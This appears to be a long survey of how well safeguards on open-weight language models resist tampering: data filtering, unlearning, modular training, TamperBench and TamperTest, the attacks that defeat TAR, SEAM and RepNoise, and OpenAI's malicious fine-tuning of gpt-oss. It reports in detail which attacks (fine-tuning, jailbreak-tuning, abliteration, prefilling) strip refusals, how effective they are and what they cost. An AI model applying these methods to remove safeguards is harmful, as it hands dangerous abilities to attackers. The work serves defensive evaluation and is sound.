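A model without knowledge of a subject may also fail to recognise the requests it ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by training models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A model whose training data had been filtered to remove whole medical documents learned this badly, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But a model whose data had been filtered to remove only medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think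 this second model had learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, it could refuse a whole subject but would struggle to distinguish permitted topics from forbidden ones within that subject.

### Why unlearning is easier to undo

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it after discovering what a model knows, without a new pretraining run. However, most methods train the model to behave as though it lacked the knowledge, which can leave much of the knowledge in the weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an idealised case.

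They pretrained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on the English alone, each with 100 million weights. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages by minimising

Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability that the English-only model gives to token i, and q_i is the bilingual model's probability for the same token. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely, and training brought it close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. Yet when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual one relearned the language much faster. They got the same result with models that had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

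A third model started from random weights and was trained to copy the same English-only predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Its outputs matched those of the bilingual model after copying, so the difference in how fast the two learned Korean must lie in their weights. The bilingual model still had Korean in its weights, and copying had only taught it to stop using it.

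This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. A developer suppresses the knowledge with any standard method, then trains a fresh model to copy the suppressed one. The fresh model learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs but does not inherit the abilities hidden in the teacher's weights. When Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, the copies always relearned the suppressed knowledge more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The copy can only be as good as its teacher, though. In arithmetic, one method left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and its copy resisted relearning less well than the other copies.

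Training a fresh model takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only damages the suppressed model before retraining it:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and receives a little noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the suppressed model's outputs. A higher α gives more resistance but requires more retraining. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of data filtering in the language and arithmetic tests while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

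The results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. It made unlearning in biology and cybersecurity harder to reverse, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the result to insufficient retraining, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A company with more compute could test this explanation. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs, so unlearning first would add little expense.

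### Finer filters and larger models

Hazardous facts sometimes appear in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from these fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A document filter must either let the fragments through or discard the useful text around them. Rathi and Radford instead trained a small classifier to label each token, then hid the medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. For the same reduction in medical ability, this harmed the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

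The effect of filtering also grew with model size, over a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The document-filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. At least at these sizes, this is evidence against the concern that larger models will infer what the filter removed.

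Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, scaling up improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. The larger filtered models learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. When the researchers removed only some viral families, performance on the others barely changed, which also suggests that the models relied on data from each family.

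However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed nearly all of this. It cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model, and most of the relevant data is public. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, also closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins.

A larger gap between filtered and unfiltered models therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap takes a lot of training to close. The clearest comparison is in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine as its test subject. Its method, also called DETER, filters out medical documents and then uses some of them to suppress what the model learns about medicine from the remaining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step on the removed documents with the sign reversed, w + η∇L instead of w − η∇L, which makes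 the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting such papers.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
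| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Document filtering became slightly easier to undo as the models grew, and adding unlearning helped little. DETER became much harder to undo, and at the largest size this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. But the attack used 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens, which a data-centre graphics card could process in about a minute. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining tokens, DETER no longer did better than token filtering on medical questions, though it still beat document filtering.

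These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer a question about a particular virus.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models have over 100 times as many. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few in its prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, so a monitoring classifier could catch it more easily. Such monitoring would help only with hosted models.

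### Cybersecurity and other dual-use skills

All of this requires the developer to separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep, which worked fairly well in the medical experiments. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model, the loss on medical questions was 4.09 higher than in an unfiltered model, but only 0.59 higher on biology questions and 0.16 higher on general ones. Virology would be harder, because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons.

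Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, because fixing a flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary code. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that is good at finding bugs might work out much of their content. Removing the code as well would ruin the model for programming, one of the main reasons people want it. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence, and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

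One response is to keep both versions. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed GRAM, which trains a model with removable parts. Each layer has a large core block of weights and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

where E_i is a block or module, and m_i is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. During training on virology papers, the virology module is also on and always learns from them, while in the main experiments the core learns from them only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete.

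Roland and colleagues trained models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module reduced performance on its subject about as much as filtering would have, and this held for models with up to 5 billion weights. One training run replaced the five that filtering would have needed to produce the same set of models. Deleted knowledge was also about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as filtered knowledge, but the attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

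A developer could release the core's weights openly and offer the cybersecurity module only to vetted customers on its own servers. It is unclear how much hacking ability this would withhold. The module learned from cybersecurity research papers, but the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The test also measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Even if deleting the module removed the model's ability to attack systems, it would also remove much of its ability to defend them. A hospital that runs the open model on its own computers to keep patient records private would have to do without help defending its systems or send its data to the developer.

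## How tamper resistance is measured and what independent tests found

The attacks on filtered models used between about half a million and 305 million tokens of text. Some researchers scored answers to questions, while others scored how well a model predicted scientific papers. Tests of trained defences vary as widely. Hossain and colleagues reviewed how the developers of TAR, Vaccine, circuit breakers and a fourth defence tested their methods, and found no shared standard that would allow a comparison. A claim that a model resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning therefore means little without a description of what the attacker did in those steps.

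### What a claim of resistance has to state

Safes have ratings for tamper resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover longer attacks or other tools, but buyers know what protection they are getting.

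A developer making a comparable claim about a model would have to name the attacks tested, such as updating every weight, training an adapter or suppressing refusals while the model runs. The developer should also report which settings the testers tried, such as the step size, and how many times they ran each attack. The report should describe the data used too, because an attacker with a good collection of hazardous documents can do more than an attacker with only harmless text.

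The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's length unless the developer also says how many examples each step uses. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) attacks models for 500 steps of 8 examples, or 4,000 examples in total. Some of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues repeated ran for twice as many steps but used sixteen times as many examples (1,000 steps of 64 examples, or 64,000 in total).

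Finally, the developer has to define a successful attack by choosing a safety score, a threshold for that score, and a limit on how much general ability the model may lose in the process.

Suppose a company claims that its model, which has unlearned hazardous biology, resists 500 steps of fine-tuning. The defence fails if the attacked model answers more than 35% of hazardous questions correctly (guessing gives 25%) while losing no more than 10% of its general ability. All figures in the table are invented.

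| Change to the original test | Hazardous questions correct after attack | General ability lost | Result for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 4% | Passes |
| Different order of training examples | 58% | 5% | Fails |
| 2,000 steps instead of 500 | 47% | 7% | Fails |
| Adapter instead of all weights | 63% | 3% | Fails |
| Larger step size | 52% | 22% | Passes |
| Larger step size, and a 25% loss allowed | 52% | 22% | Fails |

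Every row describes an attack on the same released weights. The last two rows describe the same attack and differ only in the permitted loss.

### Why TAR and RepNoise looked stronger than they were

In work first released as a preprint in December 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that two real defences from that year, TAR and RepNoise, can be this sensitive. They tested the models that the defences' developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed the defences could withstand.

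The independent researchers first repeated the RepNoise developers' attacks with the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. The published results fell within the range they observed over five runs. But at two of the three step sizes, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They repeated three attacks on TAR's biosecurity safeguard in the same way. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the score on hazardous questions to about 45%. Over five runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to that of the original Llama model.

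One run per attack is therefore too few. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single test will probably miss it, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

The attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues switched from the developers' own code to a widely used training program from Hugging Face. A slightly different schedule of step sizes made one previously erratic attack on TAR consistently recover most of the knowledge. They found that the TAR model's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and suspect that the resulting jump in the weights broke the model. Attacks that avoided the jump met little further resistance. This protection is fragile because keeping training stable is routine work for engineers.

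A model can also score low on questions it can answer because of how the tester asks them. The first released version of TAR's biosecurity model scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues used the benchmark's standard question format and looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. When they put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or people read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any tampering. A second version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

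Qi and colleagues propose a simple check on claims of unlearning. If a model has lost some knowledge, training on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. RepNoise failed this check when fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. TAR failed it after fine-tuning on the harmless text that its developers had used to preserve general ability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not recover hazardous biology from harmless text, which is good evidence that they had never learned it.

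The last problem was that the early version of the TAR paper averaged its results over 28 "adversaries", which obscured the attacks that worked. In biosecurity, 20 of the 28 were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used adapters, and these were the ones that defeated the safeguard. If 26 attacks left the score at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 29.7%. The safeguard would seem almost completely successful, even though an attacker who picked one of the two effective methods would get 65%.

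That early version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to Qi and colleagues. In the conference paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance only to "hundreds of steps". The reduced claim is more credible and agrees with the best result in independent tests, which Casper and colleagues put at several hundred steps.

Qi and colleagues found that TAR still made attacks less successful in some settings. They examined only two defences, on models with seven and eight billion weights. A broader comparison was not possible until researchers had a common set of attacks.

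### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to provide one. It has nine attacks, which they ran on 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion weights:

- two that fine-tune on harmless data, as a company adapting a model might, either by updating every weight or with an adapter
- six that fine-tune on harmful data, including one in several languages and three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with the sort of manipulative prompt that people use against closed models
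- one that alters the numbers representing the input text and leaves the weights unchanged.

For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging settings over 40 trials, for a total of 7,560 trials. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. From each search, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

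Without that limit, the most harmful version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. MMLU-Pro scores are also a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When they fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

For all 21 models, at least one attack within the limit raised harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. The other five attacks with harmful data averaged 0.76 to 0.82, so an attacker who chose one of them instead would have done only slightly worse.

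Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences, and Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by each defence's developers. TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attack on TAR could count as successful even though the attacked model was far less capable than ordinary Llama.

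CRL, a defence that extends circuit breakers, gave some protection against accidental weakening of safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model defended with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85.

These were small models, so Hossain and colleagues also ran shorter searches of 30 trials on two larger ones. An adapter trained on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Size alone did not protect the refusals, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

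A published model might represent a defence badly, for instance if its developers trained it on an unusual dataset. Hossain and colleagues therefore applied seven defences themselves to three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the defences' default settings. The results were no better:

| Defence | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
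| TAR | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two |
| CTRL, Targeted Vaccine | Average still at least 0.70, although MMLU-Pro on the Llama models had dropped from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so a score of 0.07–0.09 is no better than guessing. CTRL and Targeted Vaccine made the Llama models useless for most purposes, yet the models still answered harmful requests.

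The defences looked better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples in the data. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and one implementation of TAR, then repeated the search for the best attack. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both reached a harmfulness of 0.56. Booster lowered this to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength adapter attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher with either defence on every model. Some of these methods may still be useful against the weaker attackers their developers had in mind.

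The safeguard failures found with TamperBench are stronger evidence than passes would have been. One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but if 40 attack trials had all been unsuccessful, the forty-first might still have worked. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attack settings a tester needs to cover and which are redundant.

The benchmark also covers less than its results might suggest. Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models refuse, and left out models whose developers had filtered the training data. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a convincing but wrong answer about a pathogen could still score well.

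### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench records how harmful a model is at the end of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that this misses something, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. In TamperTest they therefore test the model every 100 steps and combine the results into a tamper resistance integral:

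TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

T is the number of steps in the attack. Safety(t) is the share of WMDP's hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong at step t, and Capability(t) is its average score on three general tests. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

For example, suppose two models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and both fall from a safety of 0.75 to 0.35. The first stays at 0.75 until step 400, while the second falls to 0.35 by step 100 and stays there. If safety changes evenly between tests, the product of capability and safety averages 0.426 for the first model and 0.234 for the second. A single test at the end would give 0.21 for both.

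Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety and capability at each step because an attacker needs a model that is unsafe and capable at the same time, while a developer wants one that is both safe and capable. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, whereas integrating the product over the attack gives zero.

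The paper ranks eleven models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with a score of 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. The TAR version of Llama came last with 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). Its safety averaged 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its capability averaged 0.144.

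The best of the defended models used latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances of its activations. It scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for undefended Llama 3.1. This difference doesn't mean much, because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was a newer version of Llama.

The integral can also be high for a model with no safeguard, because a model that never knew much biology keeps a high safety score throughout the attack. This might help explain Phi-3-Mini's position. Nor does the integral isolate the model's final state, which is what an attacker cares about. It is useful for comparing how long defences last, but a developer would need to report the final state and the capability scores alongside it.

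### Attacks on TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning

The May 2026 preprint *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tests TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefilling, two attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. The researchers trained both defences themselves on several small models and had another language model judge whether each answer was harmful. For three sets of harmful requests, the table shows the percentage that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after abliteration.

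| Requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM did very little to stop abliteration, which does not trigger its self-destruction. TAR looks considerably better, but part of its apparent safety may come from general damage to the model, since it scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for ordinary Llama. Its HarmBench figure is also doubtful, because another table in the same preprint gives 77% for what appears to be the same attack.

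Prefilling was much weaker on the eight-billion-weight models, where it raised the success rate by at most ten percentage points. It worked better on some smaller models. With SEAM on a three-billion-weight Llama, prefilling raised the rate on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%, abliteration raised it to 41%, and the two together raised it to 80%. Testing each attack separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

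The preprint proposes a remedy called Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, ART alone cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut it from 76% to 55%. ART alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared ART's effect on both kinds of attack. These are again success rates on BeaverTails.

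| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR alone did little against abliteration. Together they were the best combination in the experiment, but abliteration still succeeded on two requests out of three. Against TAR alone, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 26% on the same set of requests in the main comparison. A gap that large between two experiments in one preprint is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a defence. ART also needs independent testing, because its developers chose the attacks used against it.

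### Whether an ordinary attacker would do as well

Someone could object that these tests exaggerate the danger, because few people would run 40 trials of an attack and keep the most successful one. A worst-case score may therefore describe a very rare attacker.

The abliteration tests provide some support for this. For the largest model, the success rates above come from trying 96 combinations of settings and counting a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single combination chosen at random, abliteration succeeded on 4% of the BeaverTails requests against SEAM, barely more than the 2% without an attack. A real attacker would also have to recognise which of the 96 answers was good, which may be hard for someone who does not know the subject.

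However, an attacker can achieve most of the full search's success rate with a little effort. Twenty random combinations achieved, on average, 60% of that rate, and ten that the researchers had first selected by trying them on other requests achieved 85% of it. Against SEAM, even one combination selected this way succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests.

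TamperBench supports the same conclusion for fine-tuning. In undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the average over all malicious attacks was 0.82–0.85, only slightly below the worst case of 0.86–0.90. The choice of attack therefore matters little, but the settings may still matter, because the average uses only the best settings found for each attack.

The objection is strongest for accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents is not looking for settings that remove the safeguards, so the scores after harmless fine-tuning and the results against weakened attacks are better guides to its risk. The objection is much weaker for deliberate attacks on a published model, because a program can search for settings that work, and one person who finds them can share the stripped model with people who would never have found them. A developer should report both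 figures, because one reflects the risk of accidents and the other the risk of deliberate attacks.

### What an attack costs

The number of fine-tuning steps in an attack matters only because the attacker has to pay for them, and at present they are cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at about $200. Even at the higher figure, 40 trials of that length would cost $8,000, which is affordable for a small criminal group and trivial for a state.

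The post also covers how these costs will change, using two estimates from Epoch AI. Each year, computing hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper for the same performance, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these make a given result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. Suppose a developer wants the cost of breaking a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, the attack must cost about $27,000 today (10,000 × 1.4³). If algorithms also keep improving at the estimated rate, it must cost about $740,000 (10,000 × 4.2³). The second figure is much less certain because algorithmic progress is uneven, according to the post.

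Larger models cost more to fine-tune, which helps the developer. The post assumes that the cost C grows with the number of weights N as

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the known cost for a model of size N₀, here $200 for seven billion weights. If k is 1, cost rises in proportion to size, and an attack on a model with 700 billion weights would cost $20,000. That falls short of even the lower target.

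The value of k therefore matters, but there is little evidence about it. Processing a token takes computation roughly in proportion to a model's size, so k would be about 1 if every model needed the same amount of text to relearn a subject. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn, which would lower k. Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments measured how much text an attacker needed at four model sizes. A rough calculation from the smallest and largest models gives a k of about 0.9 for document filtering and 1.8 for DETER. The second figure would be very good news if it held for large models, but the largest model tested had only about one billion weights.

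Once breaking a safeguard costs as much as training a similar model from scratch, making it harder to break adds no useful protection, because an attacker could train a model instead. The cost of training is also falling. The post estimates that training Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences with 40 billion weights, cost about $10 million. At the faster rate of decline, training an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 in about four years.

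All these estimates count only computation. An attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge also needs suitable documents and someone who can run the training. According to the post, AI agents will soon do much of the engineering, which is plausible because fine-tuning is well documented. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the documents would be, and none of the tests above measured how long a malicious group would need to collect them.

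## What tamper resistance can and cannot justify in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights may want to cite a tamper-resistant safeguard as a reason to go ahead. A good score against fine-tuning is not enough for that, because the model might be harmless without the safeguard or dangerous despite it. The full argument has five premises:

1. With the safeguard removed, the model would be dangerous.
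2. That danger exceeds what existing models and other sources already make possible.
3. The safeguard makes misuse considerably more expensive for some class of attacker.
4. Much of the expected harm would come from that class.
5. The protection lasts long enough to matter, even though people share stripped copies.

If a model would add no danger with its safeguards removed, the developer can release it however weak those safeguards are. If it would add danger, the safeguards have to prevent enough of the harm, for long enough, to make release acceptable.

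### OpenAI's attack on its own model

To find out how dangerous a model is without its safeguards, someone has to remove them. Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

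They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to improve its skills in biology by training it to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string.

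They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its internal safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. It was generally the most capable open model, but mostly by small margins. Its clearest lead was in finding faults in unpublished laboratory protocols. On that test, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four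 more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, more than a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

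OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after this fine-tuning, and the company released it. That conclusion assumed that the refusals would fail, so it did not depend on tamper resistance. Data filtering did not seem to help much either. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining, but with its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

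A better attacker might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that such pretraining would not have produced quick gains, but this is weaker evidence than a direct test. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It declined to let the model make several attempts and keep the best in every evaluation. It had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain.

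### Danger beyond what is already available

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how much releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It reports a broad consensus for judging openness by marginal risk. Marginal risk can be negative, for example if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

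The comparison with open rivals supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 indicates that gpt-oss was below the High level, but not that it added little, because attackers could not obtain the version of o3 that never refused. They would have had to trick the public version into answering, and OpenAI could have closed their accounts.

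The baseline for marginal risk also changes as other open models come out. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Releasing the same model a few weeks earlier would therefore have carried a higher marginal risk.

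Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's approach for this reason. A simple sum shows the problem. Let M₀ be the danger of the worst open model today, and Mₖ the danger of the worst one after k more releases. The marginal risk of release k is Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁, and the total over n releases is

(M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁) = Mₙ − M₀

Suppose, with invented figures, that today's most dangerous open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability and that society could not cope with a score of 60. Ten releases that each add two points would raise the score to 60, but if the test has a margin of error of three points, no single increase would look significant. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so that small increases do not add up to a high level of danger.

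Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI relied on its own framework and had no external oversight. This is partly unfair, given the outside reviewers and SecureBio's tests. But OpenAI decided which recommendations to follow, and none of the reviewers could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues also say that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Even if OpenAI had held gpt-oss back, attackers would soon have had a model about as capable. This limits what one careful developer can achieve, but it is also a reason to want common standards.

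### Which attackers a safeguard stops

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors by what each can do with a downloaded model. This list is more useful for open weights than IBM's three classes. The table sets these four groups against the three places where a safeguard can sit. Its entries are rough judgements based on the tests described in earlier sections, most of which used small models.

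| Attacker | Filter in the surrounding software | Refusals trained into the weights | Knowledge kept out of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user: leaves the weights alone, uses published jailbreaks and tools | Works if left switched on | Stop casual requests, but not every published jailbreak | Protects unless the user can supply the facts in a prompt |
| Skilled developer: one machine and public fine-tuning tools | No protection | Usually fail for tens of dollars or less | Protects unless the developer has suitable documents |
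| Professional team: full fine-tuning and custom software | No protection | Little protection | Delays the team while it collects documents |
| Well-resourced actor: data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | No protection | Little protection | May only cause a short delay |
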